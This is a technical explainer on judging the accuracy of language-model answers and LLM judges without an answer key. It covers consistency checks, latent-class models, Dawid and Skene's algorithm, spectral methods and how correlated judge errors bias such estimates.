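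Kernels can have bugs too. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that passed both Lean's kernel and an independent one in July 2026. Lean has since added more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them comes with a proof that its checking rules are consistent, assuming the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The software that runs the kernel could still have bugs, but that is a much smaller worry than the reliability of a language model.

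### Consistency checks

Most questions have no check as strong as these, but the answers to different questions can still constrain one another. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) applies such constraints to classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong, even though they answer different questions.

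Constraints can also rule out answer keys. For example, a phrase can't name both a city and an animal. If a phrase names neither, reversing the key would label it as both, so the reversed key must be wrong. To estimate error rates from constraints, Platanios and colleagues also assumed that classifiers tend to be right. On seven categories, their estimates for six classifiers were off by about 2.5 percentage points each, compared with 3.8 for the best competing method.

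Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the same logic to models whose answers nobody can grade. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change its true value. Among 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, so in each of those at least one rating was off by more than 0.25. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A good score on random positions is therefore weak evidence about the worst ones.

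In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent language models on the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, a 90% chance that its report is true if the source is careful, and a 40% chance that the report is true if it isn't. The overall chance that the report is true must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If the model says 60% when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong.

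Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, with every probability requested in a separate call. Potash built the questions to have known true probabilities, so consistency can be compared with accuracy. Both columns below are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Average gap between direct and calculated answers | Average error of direct answers |
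|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The gap between the two answers can't be larger than their combined errors, so it sets a minimum on error, as disagreement between judges does. This minimum is low: for GPT-6.1 Sol, it proves only that the two kinds of answer are off by at least 0.04 on average, while the direct answers were actually off by 0.34. Gemini and GLM were equally inconsistent, but Gemini's error was nearly twice GLM's.

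The gaps were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Someone with time to review only a few answers could sensibly start with the least consistent ones, but still wouldn't know which of the two answers to correct. When the gap was large, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, and the calculated answer was usually worse for Haiku.

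A model can also be consistent without being useful. If it answers 50% regardless of the evidence or the kind of source it is told to assume, it passes Potash's test perfectly. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes the same problem in logic tests, where a model that gives no answer on whether a conclusion follows cannot contradict itself.

Training or prompting a model to be consistent may not make it more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters' results on ten consistency checks with their later accuracy. Some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, had correlations above 0.9 with accuracy, while others had little correlation with it. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to satisfy some of the checks improved neither its consistency on the other checks nor its accuracy. A correlation found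 among ordinary models may not hold once developers optimise for the check.

### Deciding whether a check is enough

Before relying on a check, a practitioner should ask whether they have the resources to run it, whether it is complete, and whether it covers the claim being made. A complete check catches every wrong answer, or misses one only with a known, small probability.

Suppose a model plans a delivery route through 50 towns and claims that it is 900 km long and that no shorter route exists. Adding up the distances is a quick way to settle the first claim, but nobody knows a method that can always confirm quickly that a route is the shortest. Finding a shorter route would refute the second claim, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it. Software tests are usually quick to run but incomplete, so a program that passes 200 tests could still be wrong on the next input.

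Even a complete check on past answers doesn't prove that the model's future answers will be right. But if the check takes little effort, the user can run it on each new answer and discard the ones that fail, and may never need to know the model's accuracy.

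## Exact accuracy estimates when judges err independently

Few questions come with a check that can prove an answer right, so evaluators usually have to rely on judges. The three-judge table put no limits on θ, because every possible key could account for it. That changes if the judges' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's both among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones.

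For example, judge 1 may wrongly fail some correct answers. Under conditional independence, judge 2 passes the same share of those answers as of the correct answers that judge 1 passed. If the two judges agree more often than their pass rates alone would produce, it must be because both judges' verdicts depend on whether the answer is correct. The size of this extra agreement therefore gives information about their accuracy.

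Statisticians call this a latent-class model because each answer belongs to an unseen class, correct or incorrect, that explains the verdicts. Independence is a strong assumption that language models with similar training will often violate.

### Counting facts and unknowns

With R judges, there are 2R + 1 unknowns, consisting of each judge's sensitivity and specificity, plus θ. The judges' table has 2^R rows, but only 2^R − 1 of the shares are free to vary because they add up to one. Walter and Irwig (1988) compared these two counts for medical tests in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*.

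| Judges | Sets of answers | Unknowns | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 2, with different θ | 6 | 6 |

If the judges err independently, a full account of the three-judge table takes seven numbers instead of fifteen, and the table supplies seven.

Two judges are not enough to determine θ exactly, even if they err independently. Judges 1 and 2 passed 62% and 56% of the answers, and both passed 44.8%. These rates fit a θ of 0.6, with sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.8 and specificities of 0.8 for both judges. They also fit a θ of 0.5, with sensitivities of 0.97 and 0.848 and specificities of 0.73 and 0.728. If both judges have a positive J, independence limits θ to between 0.376 and 0.775, whereas without independence the same rates would not narrow θ at all. At the lower end of this range neither judge ever fails a correct answer,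 and at the upper end neither ever passes an incorrect one.

An analyst needs outside information to get a single number from two judges. Evans uses prior distributions, which state how plausible each value is before seeing the data. In the worked example, two classifiers sort 150 items, and the prior for each sensitivity and specificity centres on 83%. The estimated share of positive items is 29.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. That standard deviation must be too small, since even a complete answer key for 150 items would leave one of about 3.7 points.

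### Solving the three-judge table

With three judges, we can solve for the unknowns directly. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Judge i passes an answer with probability (1 − specificity) + Y × Ji, and its overall pass rate is (1 − specificity) + θ × Ji. So the judge's chance of passing a given answer differs from its overall pass rate by Ji × (Y − θ).

The covariance of two judges is the share of answers that both passed, minus the product of their pass rates. Under independence, it equals the average of Ji(Y − θ) × Jj(Y − θ). The average of (Y − θ)² is θ(1 − θ), which we can call v, so

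covariance of judges i and j = v × Ji × Jj

The third central moment does the same for all three judges at once. For each answer, take each judge's verdict (1 or 0) minus its pass rate, multiply the three results, and average over the answers. The average of (Y − θ)³ is v(1 − 2θ), so

third central moment = v × (1 − 2θ) × J1 × J2 × J3

Ameur and colleagues state the same equations. For the three-judge table, the calculation goes as follows.

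1. Judges 1 and 2 both passed 4,480 answers, so their covariance is 0.448 − 0.62 × 0.56 = 0.1008. For judges 1 and 3 it is 0.394 − 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.084, and for judges 2 and 3 it is 0.352 − 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.072.
2. The third central moment is −0.01008.
3. Square the third moment and divide by the product of the three covariances. The Js cancel, which leaves (1 − 2θ)²/v, or 1/v − 4. Here the result is 0.1667, so v = 0.24.
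4. θ(1 − θ) = 0.24 means that θ is either 0.6 or 0.4. If the judges have positive Js, the negative third moment requires 1 − 2θ to be negative, so θ is 0.6.
5. Multiply the two covariances that involve judge 1 and divide by the third: 0.1008 × 0.084 / 0.072 = 0.1176. This equals v × J1², so J1 = 0.7. The same step gives J2 = 0.6 and J3 = 0.5.
6. Each judge's pass rate minus θ × J is the share of incorrect answers that it passes. This is 0.2 for all three.

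| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Accuracy against the majority key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.870 |
| Judge 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.846 |
| Judge 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.798 |

Using the majority vote as the answer key overstates the accuracy of all three judges, especially judge 3. In this solution, the majority is wrong on about 10% of the answers.

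The solution also gives each answer a probability of being correct. This probability is 99% if all three judges passed the answer, 91% if only the first two did (pattern 110), and 72% if only the last two did (011). A majority vote treats these three patterns alike.

If the 10,000 answers are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for θ is about 2.1 percentage points. With the answer key, the margin would be 1.0 points, so reaching the same precision without the key takes about five times as many answers. With only 50 answers and no key, the margin would be about 30 points.

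In a real example from Walter and Irwig, three radiologists examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the radiologists missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of the cases, with false alarm rates of 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. Walter and Irwig found these values by numerical search, but the formulas above give the same ones. Scoring each radiologist against the majority would have given miss rates of only 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%.

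These estimates are much less certain than they look because only about 92 of the men had the condition. The standard error of the second reader's miss rate is 17 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 2% to 69%.

The model's perfect fit to the three-judge table is no evidence that the errors are independent, because seven unknowns can match almost any seven facts. The world in which a quarter of every row is correct fits just as well. A few tables would refute independence. For example, no set of Js could produce two positive covariances and one negative one. A fourth judge would leave six extra facts for testing the model, although Walter and Irwig warn that such tests often miss real violations.

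### The label swap

Step 4 assumed that the judges' Js are positive. Without that assumption, a second solution fits the table equally well. It comes from swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" throughout, which changes θ to 0.4 and the Js to −0.7, −0.6 and −0.5. The judges' accuracies are then 0.14, 0.20 and 0.26. Both solutions give every pattern of verdicts the same probability, so collecting more verdicts cannot distinguish them.

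To rule out the label swap, analysts assume that judges are better than chance, meaning that J is positive. This is different from being right more than half the time, as we saw with the judge that passes everything. In the three-judge table, all the covariances are positive, so the Js have the same sign, and it is enough to assume that any one judge is better than chance.

Larger panels may contain both good and misleading judges. The signs of the covariances then divide the judges into two groups but don't show which group is the good one. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes that more than half of the judges are better than chance, so the larger group must be the good one. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it could fail on questions chosen because most people get them wrong.

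A few labels can replace this assumption. Judge 1 is right 86% of the time in one solution and 14% in the other. If we label five randomly chosen answers and check whether judge 1 was right on most of them, we will choose the true solution about 98% of the time.

Independence rules out all but two values of θ, so a mild assumption is enough to determine which is correct. Without independence, a similarly mild assumption, that correct answers get more passes on average, barely narrowed θ.

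### Two judges on two sets of answers

An analyst with only two judges can have them grade a second set of answers instead of adding a third judge. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed this for two medical tests used in two populations. They assumed that the tests err independently given the truth, that the populations have different prevalences, and that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences).

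Suppose judges 1 and 2 also grade answers to a set of harder questions. Judge 1 passes 41% of the answers, judge 2 passes 38%, and 24.4% pass with both judges. Let θA and θB be the true pass rates on the original and harder sets, and let Δ = θA − θB.

1. Judge 1's pass rate is 0.21 lower on the harder set, and judge 2's is 0.18 lower. Since the error rates are the same, these drops equal Δ × J1 and Δ × J2. Their product, 0.0378, is Δ² × J1 × J2.
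2. The covariance of the two judges is 0.1008 on the original set and 0.0882 on the harder set. These equal θA(1 − θA) × J1 × J2 and θB(1 − θB) × J1 × J2.
3. Dividing each covariance by 0.0378 cancels the Js, which gives θA(1 − θA) = (8/3)Δ² and θB(1 − θB) = (7/3)Δ².
4. The only solutions are θA = 0.6 with θB = 0.3, and the label swap, θA = 0.4 with θB = 0.7. The first gives J1 = 0.7 and J2 = 0.6, as before.

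The method works because knowing which set an answer came from is like having a third judge's verdict. The set is evidence about whether the answer is correct, and it is unrelated to the two judges' mistakes if their error rates are the same in both sets. But judges may well make more mistakes on harder questions, and then the third verdict's errors are related to theirs.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data covered 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. For comparison, among 362 patients in the sanatorium study with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

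This is encouraging, but it checks only the miss rates, not the false alarm rates. The example also fits poorly with the paper's own advice. Hui and Walter say independence is reasonable for tests that work on unrelated principles, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests here look for a swelling on the arm.

### When the counts match but the solution fails

A unique solution requires at least as many facts as unknowns, but that isn't sufficient. In the Hui-Walter design, if both sets have the same θ, the second set repeats the facts from the first. There are still nominally six facts and six unknowns, but Δ is zero and the calculation can't give a unique solution.

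The three-judge solution fails in the same way if a judge has a J of zero. Suppose judge 3 tossed a coin for every answer. Its covariances with judges 1 and 2 and the third moment would all be zero, so step 3 would divide zero by zero. Judge 3 would still be identifiable as the useless one, because judges 1 and 2 would covary with each other. But θ could be anything from 0.376 to 0.775, the same range as with two judges.

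If two of the three judges were useless, every covariance would be zero and θ could be anything from 0 to 1. The covariances would also all be zero if the model were always right, because v would then be zero. The verdicts alone therefore can't distinguish a model that is always right from a panel with two useless judges.

A nearly useless judge is also a problem. If judge 3 had a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.80, its J would be 0.05. The three judges would still determine θ exactly in theory, but with 10,000 answers the margin of error for θ would grow from about 2 percentage points to about 17. Restoring the original precision would take about 66 times as many answers.

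In 1974 the statistician Leo Goodman described a less obvious failure, with four judges and three hidden classes. In our setting the classes might be correct, partly correct and incorrect, while the judges still only pass or fail each answer. The model has 14 unknowns: two for the sizes of the classes and twelve for the four judges' pass rates in the three classes. A four-judge table supplies 15 facts, one more than the number of unknowns. However, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, explain that the tables this model can produce vary in only 13 independent ways. Infinitely many settings of the 14 unknowns therefore produce the same table.

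In 2004, specialists published conditions meant to guarantee a solution with no others nearby for models in which the classes and verdicts also depend on known characteristics, such as age. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (Ouyang and Xu, 2021) showed that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

### More classes and more judges

A theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s gives a sufficient condition for determining judges' error rates from their verdicts. It covers three judges who err independently and any number r of hidden classes, all of which must occur. Each judge has a table with one row per class, listing the probability of each verdict for answers in that class. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If the three Kruskal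 ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, the verdicts determine the size of every class and all the judges' error rates, but not which class is which.

With two classes and pass/fail verdicts, a judge's table has the rows (sensitivity, 1 − sensitivity) and (1 − specificity, specificity). Its determinant is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is J, so its rank is 2 if J is not zero and 1 if it is. Kruskal's condition requires the three judges' ranks to total at least 6, so it holds exactly when all three have a nonzero J.

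Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to larger panels by sorting the judges into three teams and treating each team's pattern of verdicts as a single verdict. Two pass/fail judges can give four different patterns, enough to tell three classes apart. With three classes, the ranks must add up to at least 8. Five judges in teams of two, two and one can reach 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, while four judges can reach only 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 pass/fail judges are enough for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three judges are therefore enough for two classes, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight.

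The result for larger panels is that the model is "generically identifiable": the verdicts determine the unknowns, though not which class is which, unless the unknowns take certain special values. These values occupy zero volume in the space of possibilities, just as a line has zero area in a plane. Allman and colleagues conclude that analysts are unlikely to meet them in practice.

That would be convincing if judges' error rates were drawn at random, but a badly written prompt could easily produce a judge that passes every answer, which has a J of exactly zero. The theorem also assumes that the errors are independent and that the analyst knows the number of classes. And it concerns unlimited data. It covers a judge with a J of 0.05, but a useful estimate for that judge would need a vast number of answers.

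### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Real panels often have more than three judges, more than two labels and some missing verdicts, so analysts usually fit the model by computer. The standard method, from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), searches for the error rates and class sizes that make the observed verdicts most probable. In one application, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

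For pass/fail verdicts, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose a provisional key, such as the majority's verdicts.
2. Treat this key as true, and calculate θ and each judge's sensitivity and specificity from it.
3. Use these numbers to calculate the probability that each answer is correct. For the pattern 011, multiply θ by the chances that judge 1 fails a correct answer, judge 2 passes one and judge 3 passes one. Do the same for an incorrect answer, starting from 1 − θ. The first product divided by the sum of both is the probability.
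4. Use these probabilities as the new provisional key, and go back to step 2. An answer with a probability of 0.8 now counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an incorrect one.
5. Stop when the numbers no longer change noticeably.

On the three-judge table, the estimates develop like this.

| | θ | Accuracy of judge 1 | Accuracy of judge 2 | Accuracy of judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's verdicts | 0.583 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
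| After one update | 0.587 | 0.853 | 0.817 | 0.761 |
| After three updates | 0.590 | 0.852 | 0.805 | 0.745 |
| Final values | 0.600 | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.740 |

Starting from the majority's verdicts also avoids the label swap, because it leads to the solution in which the judges are mostly right, while starting from the opposite answer key would lead to the swapped one.

Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". Each update makes the observed verdicts at least as probable as before. But Jaffe and colleagues point out that the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the estimates improves the fit to the verdicts, although a very different set of estimates would fit better. Running it from several starting points is a sensible precaution.

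The number of unknowns grows quickly with more labels. On a four-point scale, each judge has 12 error rates, so there were 60 to estimate for the five anaesthetists, plus three class sizes. Walter and Irwig expected such estimates to be very unstable except in large samples.

The model can work well on real data. A tutorial at the EACL conference on computational linguistics applied it to RTE, a dataset of about 800 items with known answers, in which annotators judged whether one text implies another. The model estimated the class shares at 48% and 52%, when the true shares were 50% each. Its inferred labels were about 93% accurate, 3 percentage points better than a majority vote.

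### The spectral method

Jaffe and colleagues found a way to avoid the step-by-step search. Their method extends the three-judge calculation to any larger number of judges:

1. Calculate the covariance of every pair of judges.
2. Find one number for each judge such that the product of any two judges' numbers is as close as possible to their covariance. If the errors are independent, a judge's number is √v × J. For the three-judge table, the numbers are 0.343, 0.294 and 0.245.
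3. Calculate the third central moment for every group of three judges, and compare it with the product of their three numbers. The ratio, −0.408 for our table, equals (1 − 2θ)/√v and so gives θ.
4. Divide each judge's number by √v to get its J, then use its pass rate to work out its sensitivity and specificity.

With ten judges, the method uses all 45 pairs and all 120 groups of three. It is called spectral because step 2 resembles finding the main eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Jaffe and colleagues proved that the errors of the estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. Having the answer key would make the error in estimating θ smaller for any given n, but it would not make the error shrink at a faster rate.

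Jaffe and colleagues also tested the method on real data. They trained ten classifiers, each on 200 examples, to separate gamma rays from background noise in a dataset of 19,000 events, and used the estimated error rates to weight the classifiers' votes. The weighted vote had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) about 2% higher than that of an earlier spectral method, and it was higher in all 30 repetitions. Both methods clearly beat a majority vote, even though the classifiers' errors were not fully independent. However, this comparison tests only the combined verdicts, and weights can improve a vote even if the error rates behind them are somewhat wrong.

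When there are more than two labels, an analyst can apply the method to each label in turn, treating it as a pass and all the others as a fail. This gives each label's true share of the answers and how often each judge recognises it. But Jaffe and colleagues proved that the averages and covariances from these splits cannot, in general, determine which wrong label a judge tends to choose.

### Current practice

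Dawid and Skene's model is still commonly used, and evaluators now apply it to language models. Toloka's software library includes the algorithm as *DawidSkene*. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, has a version with prior distributions, and notes that using flat priors and an optimiser gives the same answer as the 1979 algorithm. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the model to pass/fail verdicts from language-model judges, and resolves the label swap by choosing the solution that agrees better with the majority.

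Some evaluators run the algorithm with too few judges. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used labels from only two language models. With two judges, many solutions fit the labels equally well, so the result depends on the starting point and any priors. The study set the starting point with 400 human labels and used priors that favoured accurate judges, and these choices, rather than the models' agreement, determined which solution the algorithm returned.

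Small evaluation sets are another difficulty. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared ways of combining scores from five language-model judges by measuring how closely the resulting rankings matched human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, the rank correlation was 0.521 for a plain average and 0.555 for Dawid and Skene's model. With only 50 summaries, the two were almost level, at 0.526 and 0.529. On 50 machine translations, the model did slightly worse than the plain average. Ahn explains that the model uses a separate error table for each judge, which has too many entries to estimate from so few items.

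Ahn's method, AGORA, describes each judge with fewer numbers and treats quality as a continuous scale. It matched Dawid and Skene's model on the full set of summaries, at 0.556, and did better on the sets of 50, at 0.550. That is a reason to prefer AGORA for ranking from a small set, but a better ranking doesn't establish that the estimated error rates are right.

When human labels are affordable, Ameur and colleagues recommend labelling a random sample by default and using the three-judge calculation only to see how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions. For panels without labels, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests starting with a simple baseline that assumes judges err independently, then moving to a model with shared errors if the judges' verdicts are still correlated after accounting for the estimated true labels.

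## How shared errors mislead label-free estimates

The three-judge formulas are exact only if the judges err independently. If they share errors, the formulas can fit the verdicts perfectly and still give badly wrong estimates. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones, and θ is 0.5. Judge 1 decides independently, but judge 3 copies every verdict from judge 2. With 10,000 answers, we would expect these counts.

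| Verdicts of judges 1, 2, 3 | Number of answers | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3,400 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 011 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 000 | 3,400 | 200 |

Judge 1's covariance with each of the others is 0.09, the covariance of judges 2 and 3 is 0.25, and the third central moment is zero. With these values, the formulas give a θ of 0.5, which happens to be right. But they also give the two copies, judges 2 and 3, a J of 1, which would make them perfect. Judge 1, the only independent judge, gets a J of 0.36, which corresponds to 68% accuracy.

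If judges err independently, two of them can agree on every answer only if both are always right or both are always wrong. The formulas therefore treat judge 2's verdicts as the answer key. Judge 1's estimated accuracy is then its rate of agreement with judge 2, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The formulas also give an answer with the pattern 011 a 100% probability of being correct, when the true probability is 50%.

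Even if judges 2 and 3, the copies, were right only 60% of the time and judge 1 were right 90% of the time, the formulas would estimate the copies' accuracy at 100% and judge 1's at 58%.

### What a fourth judge can test

With three judges, no test of fit can expose this mistake. The estimates use all the information in the counts, so the wrong solution predicts the counts exactly and nothing is left to test whether the judges' errors are independent. With a larger panel, an analyst can sometimes show that they aren't, but correcting the estimates also requires knowing which judges share errors.

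In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) measured how well the usual methods detect shared errors. They simulated four medical tests, two of which shared errors among people with the disease. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and strength of dependence. Depending on the method, overall checks of fit detected a problem in 64.5% to 74.3% of the data sets.

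Analysts often look for the responsible pair of tests by comparing each pair's observed correlation with the correlation the fitted model predicts. This method flagged the right pair in only 12.1% of the data sets. It flagged the other two tests, which shared no errors, in 64.9%. Larger samples made this false alarm more common, and stronger dependence made the right pair harder to find.

This happens because the independence model usually fits the strongest agreement first, as it did with the copied judge. In one setting, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The dependent pair agreed on 87% of people and the unrelated pair on 82%. The fitted model predicted 86% and 79%, so the larger misfit was in the unrelated pair rather than the dependent one. The method worked mainly when the two unrelated tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

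The independence model overestimated the sensitivities of the dependent tests by a median of about 9 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, they contained it only about 5% of the time, because more data narrows the interval around the wrong value.

### Different structures, similar fit

An analyst who suspects shared errors can fit a model that allows for them, but must first decide what form they take. In 2004 the biostatisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed that, with only a few tests, models that assume different forms can fit the data about equally well but imply substantially different error rates and prevalences. In that case, comparing how well the models fit can't show which one is right.

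In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the results of five tests on 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. They assumed that one test, a laboratory culture, never gives a false positive. The other four detect antibodies, so they might share errors among infected people, uninfected people or both.

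| Where the antibody tests may share errors | Estimated sensitivity of the culture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61% | 53–69% |
| Infected people only | 60% | 52–69% |
| Uninfected people only | 74% | 59–97% |
| Both groups | 67% | 57–79% |

The independence model fitted worst. The other three predicted about equally well, with the most general one slightly ahead. But their estimates of the share of infections the culture misses were 40%, 26% and 33%, a large difference for a doctor deciding whether to trust a negative result.

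Keddie and colleagues also simulated five tests on 500 people, with 1,000 data sets for each error structure. When four of the tests shared errors among infected people, the independence model's 95% intervals contained the fifth test's true specificity only 8.3% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the correct model. Allowing for shared errors among infected people when there were none reduced efficiency by at most 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for them even when it is unclear whether they exist. They also found that assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as always correct.

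In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested models with extra terms for pairs of tests that share errors. They used 36 scenarios, mostly based on real studies, with 1,250 data sets each. Knowing which pairs to include substantially reduced the bias. But in a scenario based on childhood tuberculosis with 2,000 patients, the true model still overestimated one test's sensitivity by an average of 7 percentage points.

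Another approach was to include a term for every pair of tests and use priors that shrink unneeded terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when tests shared errors only among people with the disease. When four of five tests shared errors among people both with and without the disease, only 43% to 59% of the fits converged at the largest sample size.

The independence model can fit badly and still give unbiased estimates. This happened in the scenario based on HIV tests, probably because two of the four tests were almost perfect and dominated the result. So a failed test of fit shows that independence is false, but not how biased the estimates are.

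### How much language models' errors overlap

There is strong evidence that language models do not make errors independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among the 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

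Some overlap in errors is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But if models tend to choose the same wrong options, their errors are not independent, just as they would not be if the models copied each other. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for models that came from the same company or, where known, shared an architecture.

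Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were nearly a real example of the copied judge. They were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An evaluator who chose judges from different companies to get independent opinions could easily have picked both.

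The model being graded can share errors with its judges too. If a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, it will pass any wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that such judges tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. If several judges share the graded model's mistakes, they will all pass the same wrong answers.

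### The effective number of judges

Evaluators often summarise this overlap as an effective number of judges. Using an answer key, they score each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculate the correlation between these scores for every pair of judges. If there are n judges and the average correlation is ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. It equals n when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1. Adding judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ.

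In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the judges on 1,000 items was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with this correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority vote was right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's algorithm did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

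Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of unclear sentences. Unclear sentences can't explain all of the shared errors, though, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

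*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, averaging 92% on a shared set of 400 pairs. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

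On those 400 pairs, the correlation between leading models' errors and open-weight models' errors was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. It also doesn't show the pattern of errors. In some of their experiments, a small group of judges failed together and the average correlation fell, even as the majority became less reliable.

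The effective number also doesn't test for conditional independence, because judges' errors can be correlated overall even when they are independent given the truth. Suppose two judges pass every correct answer and toss separate coins for the incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct, their errors have a correlation of one third, because both judges err only on incorrect answers. Kohli's simulation allows for this by giving each judge a separate error rate for each true label, and still leaves a gap of 22 percentage points.

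Calculating ρ requires labels, so someone who has only verdicts can't find their own panel's effective number. They can borrow a value from a similar panel, but this assumes that members share errors to the same extent in both panels.

### Repairs and what they assume

Each of the available repairs replaces independence with a weaker or different assumption about how the judges err.

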